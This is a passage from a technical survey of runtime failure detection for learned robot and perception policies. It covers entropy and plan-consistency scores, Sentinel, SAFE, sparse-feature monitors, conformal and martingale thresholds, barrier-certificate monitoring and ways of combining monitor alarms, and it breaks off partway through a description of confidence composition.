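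Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use entropy for this reason. Their program sorts the sampled commands for each future step into bins and adds up the entropy of the steps:

s = Σ Eᵢ, with Eᵢ = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of samples in each bin. With ten bins, the entropy is 0.69 for the two clear routes and 2.30 for the evenly spread positions, so entropy ranks the two cases correctly.

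Neither measure detects a policy that is consistently wrong. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, tested OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter VLA, on simulated tasks that each had a single fixed instruction in its training data. Rewording the instruction cut its success rate from 85.6% to 47.6%. When they sampled four actions for the reworded instruction and had the robot carry out the one closest to the others, success rose only to 58.0%. The new wording biases all the samples in the same way and, as with an ensemble, their spread cannot reveal an error they share.

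### Agreement between successive plans

When a robot replans after k steps of an H-step plan, the last H − k commands of the old plan cover the same time steps as the first H − k commands of the new one. If these overlapping commands repeatedly disagree, the policy is probably switching between different courses of action.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, turn this into a score that needs only one plan at a time. For each coordinate of the gripper's position, the monitor averages the gap between the old and new plans over the overlapping steps, and divides by the distance v that the new plan covers in that direction:

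ŝ = average of |old − new| / v

The score is relative to the length of the movement, so a gap of 1 centimetre scores 0.25 in a 4-centimetre movement but 0.05 in a 20-centimetre one. Policies sometimes change plans for good reasons, so the monitor smooths the score with sₜ = 0.9 sₜ₋₁ + 0.1 ŝₜ, where ŝₜ is the unsmoothed score, and only persistent changes raise it much.

An even simpler signal is how often the commanded motion reverses direction. In 450 runs with three kinds of policy, *How VLAs Fail Differently* (2026) found that this rate predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.93. Checking for speed-limit violations, which the paper calls the most common safety check in deployed code, reached only 0.41 to 0.69; an arm can waver without moving fast.

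### Novelty inside the policy

A monitor can also check whether the policy's internal features resemble those from training or from successful runs. The Mahalanobis distance works here as it does for perception networks, but many VLAs build each plan from random noise, so their features change even when the image stays the same. Seligmann and colleagues therefore compute the features with the same noise every time. They measure a separate distance for each position in the plan and keep the largest.

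Random network distillation replaces the distance with two small networks. The first, g, has random weights that never change. Engineers train the second, f, to reproduce the output of g on features φ from successful runs. The score is

s = ‖f(φ) − g(φ)‖

The two networks agree on features like those in the training runs and usually disagree elsewhere. Xu and colleagues propose another score, logpZO, which uses a network that maps ordinary observations to standard normal noise. The score is the squared length of the resulting noise vector, which is usually improbably large for an unfamiliar observation.

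Like other novelty scores, these can flag an unfamiliar state that the policy handles well and miss a mistake in a familiar one.

### Estimates of progress

To detect a steady but wrong plan, a monitor has to know what the task requires. One option is a value function V(x), a learned estimate of future return. If success earns a reward of 1 and each step of delay multiplies it by γ, a run that will succeed in n steps has V = γⁿ. After k steps on course, V should have grown by a factor of 1/γᵏ, so a possible anomaly score is the shortfall:

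s = V(xₜ₋ₖ)/γᵏ − V(xₜ)

With γ = 0.99 and 100 steps to go, V is 0.37. Fifty steps later it should be 0.61. If the arm has been moving an empty gripper around, V may still be 0.37, a shortfall of 0.24.

Xu and colleagues describe an earlier method that trains a value function together with an imitation policy and uses the value function to predict failure. Training requires failed runs, because successful runs contain no examples of low value. A learned barrier function, which should stay positive while the state is safe, can similarly be used to predict violations of safety requirements. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) presents a lightweight progress monitor for VLAs.

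### Sentinel

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a monitor that combines a fast check for actions that are inconsistent over time with a slow check of task progress. Sentinel needs a description of the task and a few successful runs for calibration.

The fast check, STAC, compares whole distributions of plans, because two plans drawn from the same distribution can differ by chance. It works in four steps:

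1. The policy draws a batch of plans from the current observation.
2. After the robot has carried out k commands, the policy draws another batch.
3. The monitor computes a statistical distance D between the two batches over the steps that both cover. One choice is the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is the average similarity within the first batch, plus that within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them.
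4. It adds D to a running total, η = D₁ + D₂ + …, and raises the alarm when η exceeds a threshold that 95% of the successful calibration runs stayed below.

If half the plans in each batch pass a post on the left and half pass it on the right, D is close to zero. If most plans go left in one batch and right in the next, D is large. D is also close to zero if the plans in every batch steer the robot into the post in the same way, so STAC raises no alarm.

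The slow check is meant for such cases. A vision-language model, a general-purpose model that interprets images and text, receives a video of the run so far, the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit. It reasons about the robot's progress and then labels the run "ok" or "failure". GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, which Agia and colleagues consider acceptable because a robot that is merely failing to make progress rarely needs to be stopped immediately. With only a single image instead of the video, the model labeled every run in one test a failure, including the successful ones.

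The table shows two of the tests. In the first, two simulated robots close a box, which is sometimes an unusual size. In the second, a real robot pushes a chair into place, with ten successful and ten failed runs.

| Monitor | Box: failures caught | Box: successes flagged | Chair: failures caught | Chair: successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of sampled plans | 26% | 4% | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
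| Distance in the policy's features | 94% | 30% | – | – |
| STAC | 99% | 6% | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Vision-language model | 77% | 9% | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sentinel (either alarm) | 100% | 13% | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The policy closed 41% of the unusual boxes. The feature distance flagged all of these successful runs, while STAC flagged only 7% of them.

The box failures were mostly erratic, so the second detector caught almost no additional failures, and it doubled the false alarms. It helped far more in another set of simulations, where the changes mainly caused steady failures such as stalling or drifting away. In those simulations, STAC alone caught only 44% of failures, while both detectors together caught 93%, with 7 percentage points more false alarms. On the real robot, each detector missed some failures, but they missed different ones.

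Agia and colleagues warn that their two categories may not cover every failure, and say that Sentinel detects failures as they occur but does not predict them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a dissertation, still presented Sentinel as a monitor that needs no failure data, but by then several other groups had tested and modified the idea.

### Later detectors

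STAC was slow when Xu and colleagues ran it with 256 sampled plans, taking 1.45 seconds per step compared with about 0.04 for logpZO. In nearly all their simulations, its alarms also came, on average, after a successful run would have finished. Their own system, FAIL-Detect, learns a score such as logpZO from successful runs alone. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes accepted) was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best score for each test, chosen afterwards.

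Römer and colleagues found that STAC also treats some normal decisions as signs of trouble. When a policy that could go left or right commits to one side, its distribution of plans changes sharply, which STAC flags. Their monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the entropy of the plans is high, both summed over a short recent window. Across five tasks, its balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 68% for STAC, and its alarms came after 30% of the allowed time instead of 42%. It caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successes. When either signal alone could trigger the alarm, the monitor caught every failure but flagged 95% of successes. Römer and colleagues chose each method's window and threshold type by its results on these same tasks, so performance on a new task could be lower.

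Seligmann and colleagues let either of two scores, plan consistency or feature distance, trigger the alarm. They tested the scores on six real tasks, with about 80 runs per policy, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. In a precise block-handling task with one VLA, plan consistency reached 0.95, feature distance 0.73 and the combination 0.81. In a long task with a drawer and another VLA, the figures were 0.83, 0.90 and 0.91. The combination did worse than plan consistency alone on the blocks, but it beat the weaker score in both tasks, which is useful when nobody knows which failures to expect.

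Another approach is to train a monitor on failures. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that takes a VLA's last-layer features as input and is trained on runs labelled only as successful or failed, without marking when the failure began. The table gives the AUROC on tasks missing from the monitor's training data, for three pairings of a policy and a simulator. In this comparison, the feature scores also use failed runs, subtracting the distance to failed runs from the distance to successful ones.

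| Score | Failed runs used | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0, SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of ten sampled plans | No | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| STAC with ten sampled plans | No | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| STAC with one plan | No | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Yes | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| logpZO | Yes | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Trained network | Yes | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

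No score was best everywhere, and STAC fell from first place to chance level when the policy changed. The trained network clearly led only in the last column. It added less than a millisecond per step, while sampling ten plans made π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

The detectors differ in the examples they need:

| Work | Signal | Failed runs needed for training |
|---|---|---|
| Agia and colleagues | Successive plans, video check of progress | No |
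| Xu and colleagues | Novelty of observations | No |
| Römer and colleagues | Novelty of features, entropy of plans | No |
| Seligmann and colleagues | Novelty of features, successive plans | No |
| *SAFE* | Network trained on features | Yes |

Failed runs are hard to collect, and they can damage the robot or its surroundings. The real-robot experiment in *SAFE* used 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, or 390 in all. Engineers can calibrate a monitor's false-alarm rate on successful runs alone, but they need failed runs to measure how many failures it misses.

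A monitor can sometimes detect a wrong plan quickly without a video check. *OGAM* (2026) describes one that checks whether the attention of a vision-language-action model (VLA), meaning the part of the image that most influences it, is on the right object. In runs with reworded instructions, the monitor stopped 58 of OpenVLA's 67 failed runs and 3 of its 63 successful ones. Across the policies tested, it caught 87% to 100% of failures. In most of the failures it did not catch, the policy attended to the right object but the gripper missed it.

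### Sparse internal features

Most of these detectors give a single number, which does not explain what went wrong. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, built a monitor from features that people can name. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an internal activation x as a longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero:

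f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. On one set of OpenVLA tasks, about 50 of 16,384 features were active at a time. The researchers gave a feature a name, such as "gripper closing next", only if the description was true at least 90% of the times the feature was active. They then checked the names on new runs.

For each named feature, the monitor records five numbers: whether it is active now, how often it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has recently switched on or off. These numbers form a list z, and the anomaly score is s = w·z + w₀. The weights are learned from successful and failed runs. The monitor raises an alarm only when the score stays above a threshold for three consecutive frames. Because the score is a sum, the monitor can also report which features raised it. For example, it can show that the policy commanded the gripper to close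 while no feature for "gripper near the bowl" was active.

In simulation with the VLA π0.5, this monitor caught 99% of failures and flagged 3% of successes. A comparison monitor that used the full activations caught 95% and flagged 6%. The explanations, which a language model wrote from the active features, were less reliable and named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases.

Results on a real arm were much weaker. In a cup-stacking task, the best of several versions of the monitor caught 8 of 14 failures, with one false alarm in eight successes. Its AUROC was 0.70, compared with only 0.60 for the main version, and its 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.90 includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. It caught all six attempts that failed on the second cup but none of the four that failed on the first, because those ended before any state the monitor had learned to recognise. In a pot-and-stove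 task, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures, also with one false alarm in eight successes.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weak results to short recordings of failure. The operator stopped the arm about two seconds after things went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in a failed run showed the failure, compared with about 65% for OpenVLA in simulation. The monitor still did well when they cut the OpenVLA data to the same number of runs as on the robot, so the small number of runs was probably not the main cause.

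### Early warning or coincidence

An alarm before a failure begins may be an early warning or may be unrelated to the failure. Ahmed and colleagues define the onset of failure as the earlier of the last time the robot drops the object and the time by which 90% of successful runs had reached the first stage that the failed run never reaches. For OpenVLA, 7% to 21% of the alarms from the best version of their monitor came before the onset. For the monitor that used full activations, the share was 29% to 38% on two of the three sets of tasks.

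Ordinary false alarms are unlikely to explain the higher figures. If failing runs looked just like successful ones until the failure's onset, the full-activation monitor would raise early alarms in them about as often as it flagged successful runs, which was 2% and 7% of the time on those two sets. The early alarms therefore contain some information about how the run will end.

That information could come from a real mistake or from the starting position. If a gripper closes on empty air at step 30, but most successful runs do not lift the object until step 60, an alarm at step 40 counts as early although the mistake has already happened. Alternatively, a monitor may have learned that runs with the bowl near the table's edge usually fail, and raise an alarm before the policy has done anything wrong. Ahmed and colleagues favour an explanation of this second kind, and count fewer early alarms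 as an advantage. An alarm based on the starting position could still help an operator who can move the bowl, but it would stop working if a retrained policy usually failed from different positions. Comparing successful and failed runs from the same starting position would help to separate the two explanations.

The length of a run can also make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose every plan adds 0.1 to a running total, whether the robot is doing well or badly. If successful runs need at most 60 plans and failed ones continue to a limit of 100, a threshold just above 6 catches every failure without a false alarm, even though the score only measures the run's length. Römer and colleagues concluded that cumulative scores detect failures mostly because failed runs last longer. The trained network in *SAFE* also adds a positive number at every step, so run length may account for part of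 its AUROC.

A simple way to check that a monitor detects more than elapsed time is to compare it with a timer. Ahmed and colleagues tested a timer that raises an alarm once a run has lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. Its median delay was 49 to 158 steps after the onset, compared with 10 to 28 for their monitor, so the monitor must detect more than elapsed time.

Even an alarm that predicts failure may come when nothing can prevent it, or when the policy would have recovered by itself. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore evaluates monitors together with the interventions they trigger. It restarts the robot from saved states and measures what it takes to complete the task from there.

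## Setting thresholds and weighing evidence over time

To choose a threshold, engineers need to know how often scores from normal operation will exceed it. Chi-squared limits for residuals give a known false-alarm rate only if the residuals are Gaussian. Conformal prediction, which ranks a new score against held-out scores, works for any distribution.

### The conformal p-value

Engineers first set aside n scores from normal operation, using none of this data to train the monitor. The split conformal p-value of a new score s is roughly the share of these held-out scores that are at least as large as s:

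p = (1 + number of held-out scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

The added 1 counts the new score itself. If 3 of 199 held-out scores are at least as large as the new one, p = 4/200 = 0.02. A monitor with a false-alarm limit of 5% raises an alarm whenever p is 0.05 or less, so it would raise one here.

The limit holds if the new score and the held-out scores are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank, as Gibbs and Candès (2021) explain in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. It is therefore among the highest 5% in at most 5% of cases, whichever network produced it.

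That 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) bounds how far a single set is likely to stray from the average when the data are independent. With 999 held-out scores, the expected gap is at most 1.7 percentage points, which could be a lot if the target is 1%.

Successive camera frames are not exchangeable, because each looks much like the one before. If an oddly painted lorry pushes the score over the threshold in one frame, it will probably do so in the next fifty. A false-alarm rate of 1% may then mean a continuous minute of alarms every hundred minutes instead of a single alarm every hundred frames. Correlation also makes a calibration set less informative than its size suggests. Three thousand frames from one minute of driving cover one kind of weather and one stretch of road,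 so a threshold set from them may be wrong for the next street.

A change in environment also breaks the condition. If the held-out scores come from summer driving, snow can push the false-alarm rate far above its limit even when the vehicle drives well in it.

### Repeated testing

A monitor that checks a robot 50 times a second makes 3,000 decisions in a one-minute run. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per decision, it would raise about 30 false alarms a minute. Even at 0.1%, 95% of normal runs would contain at least one false alarm if the decisions were independent.

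Suppose the engineers want false alarms in at most 0.5% of runs. According to the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their separate chances. Each decision can therefore have a false-alarm rate of

0.005 / 3,000 ≈ 1.7 in a million

The smallest p-value that n held-out scores can produce is 1/(n + 1), so a monitor that allows about one false alarm in 600,000 scores needs about 600,000 held-out scores before it can raise any alarm. At 50 scores a second, collecting them takes 3 hours and 20 minutes of normal operation. With separate thresholds for 100 sensor channels, it would take 100 times as long. Munn and colleagues aimed for this false-alarm rate at 50 scores a second and, as a practical compromise, set thresholds a fixed margin above the highest normal scores.

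Many researchers avoid the problem by treating a whole run as one observation. Agia counts a run as flagged if the monitor raises an alarm at any time step. Ahmed and colleagues set the threshold so that a small, fixed share of successful runs would have raised a false alarm.

The conformal version compares the highest score in a new run with the highest scores in earlier normal runs. A limit of 0.5% requires 199 normal runs. At a minute each, these take 3 hours and 19 minutes to record, almost the same as before. Correlation between the frames of a run no longer matters, because only the runs have to be exchangeable. The calibration runs should therefore match later ones in length and conditions.

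Another common rule, which Ahmed and colleagues also use, requires several high scores in a row. If each frame had an independent 1% chance of a high score, three in a row would begin at about one frame in a million, or in 0.3% of one-minute runs. But if one high score follows another 90% of the time, the chance that three in a row begin at a given frame is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.8%, which is barely below the 1% chance of a single high score.

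### Adding up evidence

A weak fault may never push a single score over a strict threshold, but it can raise many scores slightly. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up these small excesses:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + sₜ − δ)

The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. Engineers set δ a little above the normal average score, so the sum keeps falling back to zero in normal operation. Suppose normal scores average 1, δ is 1.5 and τ is 5. A single score of 4 raises the sum from zero to 2.5, and it falls back to zero over about five normal steps. A fault that raises the average score to 2.5 adds 1 per step and triggers the alarm on the sixth step.

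Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, combine p-values instead, using a martingale test. For each p-value, the monitor multiplies its evidence M by

ε p^(ε − 1)

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, the factor is 5 for a p-value of 0.01, 1 for a p-value of 0.25, and 0.5 for a p-value of 1. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the factor averages one, so M has no tendency to grow. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. Ten p-values of 0.01 in a row would raise M to nearly ten million. To avoid having to choose ε, Cai and Koutsoukos average M over all its possible values.

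The method was tested in a driving simulator, where a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h and has to brake. A neural network estimates the distance from camera images, and its training images contained little or no rain. In one run with heavier rain, the estimate was wrong by almost 9 metres and the car crashed.

One version of the monitor multiplies the factors for the last ten images. With a suitable threshold, it raised no false alarms in 108 runs with light rain and detected all 92 runs with heavier rain. The average delay was 18 frames, or 0.9 seconds. At its initial speed, the car travels about 24 metres in that time.

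Images within a ten-frame window are still correlated, so M is not a true martingale. Cai and Koutsoukos chose ten frames because the average correlation between scores dropped below 0.1 for windows longer than nine frames. They found the thresholds by searching for settings with few false alarms and short delays, apparently on the same 200 runs, so the monitor may do worse on new runs.

### Tests that are valid at any moment

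Engineers can calculate the threshold for a true martingale M instead of searching for one. Suppose M starts at 1, never becomes negative, and has an expected next value no higher than its present value as long as the system is normal. Ville's inequality states that the chance of M ever reaching 1/α is at most α. To limit false alarms to at most 0.5% of runs, engineers set the threshold at 200, whether a run contains 3,000 decisions or 3 million. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for checking AI agents, points out that this threshold requires no calibration data.

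The limit holds even if an operator decides when to stop by watching M. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) contrasts this with traditional sequential tests, which require the stopping rule to be chosen in advance.

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) gives the example of a robot that sometimes ends up closer to an obstacle than predicted. Suppose, for illustration, that this should happen in at most 10% of steps. The monitor multiplies a running score M by 2.8 when it happens and by 0.8 otherwise, so at a rate of 10% the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. If a fault raises the rate to 50%, M typically reaches 200 after about 13 steps.

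Factors of 5 and 0.56 would take only about 10 steps. Each factor is the probability of an outcome with the fault divided by its probability without the fault (0.5/0.1 and 0.5/0.9). According to *E-valuator*, this ratio makes evidence grow fastest on average, but engineers can calculate it only if they know how the fault behaves.

The robot's steps can be correlated, as long as the chance of a surprise, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 10%. A martingale built from conformal p-values needs the much stronger condition that the scores are exchangeable. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, measured what happens when real data violate this condition. They monitored forecasts of, for example, weather, electricity and traffic, using the normalised innovation squared of a Kalman filter as the score. With a false-alarm limit of 5%, they expected alarms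 in at most about 7 of 135 runs on uncorrupted data, but all 135 runs raised alarms. The same program raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial exchangeable scores. A CUSUM-type test based on the same p-values also raised alarms in all 135 real runs.

Some of these alarms could have been reactions to real changes in the data, so Han and Qu ran the whole system on artificial data that never changed. It still raised alarms in all 60 runs. The Kalman filter adapted as it ran, and each alarm changed how it adapted, so the scores depended on earlier scores and alarms. A robot that slows down after an alarm creates a similar dependence, because its speed affects the next sensor readings. On one weather series, the response to the alarms made a forecasting error 12 times larger. Han and Qu recommend counting a monitor's alarms on normal data before relying on its theoretical limit.

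### Monitoring a learned barrier certificate

A monitor from October 2026 avoids the need for exchangeability by testing a claim about the robot's next step. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that limits the chance of leaving a permitted region S, which they call the safe set. It must meet three conditions:

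- B(x) ≥ 0 everywhere
- B(x) ≥ 1 outside S
- inside S, the expected value of B at the next step is no higher than its present value

The chance of ever leaving S from a starting state x₀ is then at most B(x₀). In one of their examples, the state is a single number x and S is the range from −1 to 1. At each step, the next state is x(1 − x²) times a random number whose square averages 1. With B(x) = x², the expected next value of B is x²(1 − x²)², which is never above x² in S. Starting from x = 0.4, the chance of leaving S is therefore at most 0.16.

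When B is a trained network, the third condition may be false from the start, or become false when the robot or its surroundings change. The monitor measures the change in B at each step, d = B(x′) − B(x), and multiplies its evidence M by

1 + λd

If the third condition holds, d averages zero or less, so M has no tendency to grow. With a threshold of 1/α, false alarms then occur in at most a fraction α of runs, and no calibration data is needed. The program sets λ using only earlier steps. λ is zero when B has recently been falling and larger when B has been rising steadily. It never exceeds 1/B(x), so M cannot become negative.

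Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by the vision-language-action model π0.5. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. S was a box around the workspace, and each task had its own barrier, trained on 20 normal runs. They injected six faults:

- a rotation of the arm's planar motion commands by 90, 137 or 180 degrees
- a rotation by 90 degrees combined with a dead zone, in which small commands had no effect
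- a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons on the hand

An alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints. The arm left the box in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the monitor and in 19 with it. The monitor raised no alarms in 30 fault-free runs, but with so few runs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%.

The arm left the box most often in the drawer task with the 25-newton force and in the bowl task with the two larger rotations. In those cases it left within 35 to 39 steps, or just under two seconds, before M reached the threshold.

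Cao and colleagues had already lowered the early threshold to gain time. It started at about 3.7 and rose to 10 by the end of the 300-step run. This relaxed the guaranteed false-alarm limit from 10% to about 27%. They also tried a constant threshold and one that started high:

| Threshold | False-alarm limit | Faulty runs with an alarm | Faulty runs that left the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | – | 83 of 180 |
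| Low at first | 27% | 137 of 180 | 19 of 180 |
| Constant | 10% | 131 of 180 | 40 of 180 |
| High at first | 10% | 63 of 180 | 65 of 180 |

This trade-off is provably unavoidable for thresholds that follow a fixed schedule. If the threshold is below 1/α at any step, the false-alarm rate exceeds α for some evidence process.

An alarm shows that the certificate no longer fits the robot, but the arm may still be safe. With the 10-newton force, the monitor stopped half of the runs, although the arm never left the box even without the monitor. The barriers used 134 exact values from the simulator, including object positions. A real robot would have to estimate many of these values, and perception errors would affect B.

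### Limits that adapt

Engineers can also respond to a changing environment by adjusting the limit continuously, as in the adaptive conformal inference of Gibbs and Candès. At each step, the method predicts a range for the next outcome, such as the vehicle's next position. The range is wide enough to have covered a share 1 − αₜ of past prediction errors. If the outcome falls outside the range (a breach), errₜ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The level then changes to

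αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where α is the target share of breaches and γ is the learning rate. With a target of 0.1 and a rate of 0.05, a breach moves the level from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.055. The next range is wide enough for 94.5% of past errors instead of 90%. Each step without a breach raises the level by 0.005, so nine such steps undo one breach. Three breaches in a row take the level from 0.1 to −0.035, and the range then includes every possible outcome. A higher rate adapts faster but makes the ranges fluctuate more, and Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments.

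The method works only if the outcome can be observed after every prediction. This is possible with a dynamics model, and Cao and Bansal use the method to set the radius q in their safety filter. With a perception network, the method would need another source for the true state.

The guarantee applies to any data, exchangeable or not. With the settings above, the share of breaches over T steps is within 19/T of the target, so after 3,000 steps it must be between 9.4% and 10.6%.

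This guarantee covers only the long-run average, not any single dangerous moment. A car could have almost no breaches on open roads and many at junctions, and still meet its target. Nine ranges that include every possible value followed by one that includes none would also give exactly 10% breaches, but would be useless to a planner. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods, but turning them into a limit for each moment requires the chance of a breach to vary smoothly with the level.

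Gui and colleagues show that controlling the average breach rate very tightly makes individual ranges less reliable. Even if every range had exactly a 10% chance of a breach, the number of breaches in 10,000 independent steps would vary around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 30. The adaptive method with the settings above keeps the number within 19 of 1,000, so when few breaches happen by chance, it has to make later ranges too narrow. Gui and colleagues prove that a method can avoid this loss of reliability if the permitted deviation grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of steps.

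An adaptive limit can hide a lasting fault, just as a dynamics model can when it adapts to a weak motor. The fault then shows only in the width of the ranges.

#### Taking severity into account

The standard update is the same whether a car passes slightly closer to an obstacle than predicted or hits it. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, replace errₜ with

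Lₜ = errₜ × (1 + βcₜ)

Here cₜ is the severity of a safety violation, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst, and β sets how much severity counts. With β = 5 and the same target and rate as before, the level moves from 0.1 to:

- 0.105 if there is no breach
- 0.055 after a breach without a violation
- −0.145 after a breach with a violation of severity 0.8

In the last case, the safety margin immediately rises to its maximum and stays there for 29 steps. The controller chooses only actions whose predicted safety exceeds the margin, so a violation can occur only when there is a breach. So in the long run, violations occur in at most a fraction α of steps, and their average severity over all steps is at most α/β, or 0.02 in this example.

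Wu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated systems in which the controller could perform its task better by breaking the safety rule. The table gives results for MountainCar, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. Lower values are better in all three result columns.

| Method | Target α | Steps with a violation | Average severity | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
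| Standard | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.0038 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.0008 | −1.91 |
| Standard | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.0002 | −1.94 |
| Cost-aware | 0.01 | 0.30% | 0.0001 | −1.88 |

At the same target, the cost-aware method had far fewer and milder violations, with slightly worse task performance. But the standard method with a target of 0.01 beat the cost-aware method with a target of 0.1 on all three measures. Much of the improvement in this test may come from greater caution overall, which engineers could also get by choosing a stricter target.

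The guarantees assume that the controller can always find an action that satisfies the margin, if necessary a fallback such as emergency braking. Like Cao and Bansal's filter, the method is also reactive, because it becomes more cautious only after a violation.

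## Combining component scores into one safety judgement

Suppose the taxiing aircraft has separate monitors for perception, the dynamics model and the controller. The perception score is slightly above its threshold, and the other two scores are normal. The aircraft must either continue or brake, so it needs a rule that combines the three scores into one judgement.

### Any alarm, worst score or weighted sum

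The simplest rule is to raise the alarm whenever any monitor does. The system then misses a fault only if all the monitors miss it, but their false alarms can add up. Three monitors that each raise false alarms in 1% of normal runs have a combined false-alarm rate of 3% if their false alarms never coincide, 2.97% if they are independent, and 1% if they always coincide. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the monitors wrongly rejected mostly different images. Engineers can keep the combined rate to at most 1% by allowing each monitor a third of a percent, but each monitor will then miss more faults.

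Another rule divides each component score by its own threshold and takes the largest result as the combined score. Raising an alarm whenever the combined score exceeds 1 gives the same decisions as the any-alarm rule, but engineers can also choose a different limit by recording the largest combined score in each of many normal runs. That limit gives the intended false-alarm rate however the component scores depend on one another.

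A weighted sum, s = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃, can detect a fault that raises several scores slightly, but it dilutes a fault that raises only one. Suppose the three scores are independent, normally distributed and measured in standard deviations above their usual values. For a total false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.71 for the worst score and 4.03 for the plain sum:

| Scores | Worst score | Sum |
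|---|---|---|
| 3.5, 0, 0 | 3.5, alarm | 3.5, no alarm |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, no alarm | 4.5, alarm |

Munn and colleagues found the same kind of dilution among the sensor channels of a humanoid robot. The sum is also more sensitive than the worst score to dependence between the scores. If the three scores always rose and fell together, the sum's false-alarm rate would be 9% instead of 1%, while the worst score's rate would fall to 0.33%. Römer and colleagues tried a weighted combination of their two normalised scores for robot policies, but it did no better than their usual rule and added a weight to tune for each task.

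The usual rule for combining two monitors raises an alarm only when both do. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below that of either monitor alone, but the system misses any fault that either monitor misses. The rule works poorly when the monitors check different components. For example, a camera network that always reads 2 metres too high leaves the dynamics residual unchanged, so a system that required both alarms would never react to the error. Requiring agreement works better when both monitors are meant to detect the same failure, as with the novelty and entropy scores in FIPER.

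A fair comparison of the two rules needs different thresholds for each. With strict thresholds, the either-alarm version of FIPER caught 93% of failures and flagged 57% of successes. With looser thresholds, the both-alarms version caught 91% and flagged 35%. Römer and colleagues had limited each signal to false alarms in 1% to 10% of normal runs, so by the union bound, the either-alarm version should flag at most 20% of successful runs like those used for calibration. The 57% rate is far higher, but most of the test runs had altered objects or positions, so the bound did not apply to them.

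In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about which rule to use. Their image check uses the current camera image to estimate whether a robot arm is failing. Their forecast predicts the state the planned action will lead to and scores it in the same way. The table shows how often each raised an alarm in 150 simulated runs with each of two policies.

| Alarms | OpenVLA: failures | OpenVLA: successes | π0: failures | π0: successes |
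|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 41 | 6 | 38 | 1 |
| Forecast only | 17 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Image check only | 4 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Neither | 13 | 54 | 9 | 87 |
| Total | 75 | 75 | 60 | 90 |

With OpenVLA, accepting either alarm caught 62 of 75 failures, up from 41, but also flagged 21 of 75 successful runs, up from 6. With π0, it caught 51 of 60 failures, up from 38, with two more false alarms. The either-alarm rule gave earlier warnings in all four pairings of a policy and a task set, and higher balanced accuracy in three.

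Agia gives practical reasons for using the either-alarm rule in Sentinel. An engineer can see which detector raised the alarm, and the total false-alarm rate stays low if both detectors have low rates. The detectors also don't have to run at the same speed, which matters when one checks every new plan and the other takes many seconds to return a result.

### Confidence composition

None of these rules accounts for what the system needs to stay safe. A car with two working position sensors may need only one of them, but it always needs its brakes. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) derives the combination rule from a safety proof.

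**1. Verify the system under stated assumptions.** A verification program calculates every state that the control loop could reach and checks that all of them are safe. It can do this only under assumptions of three kinds:
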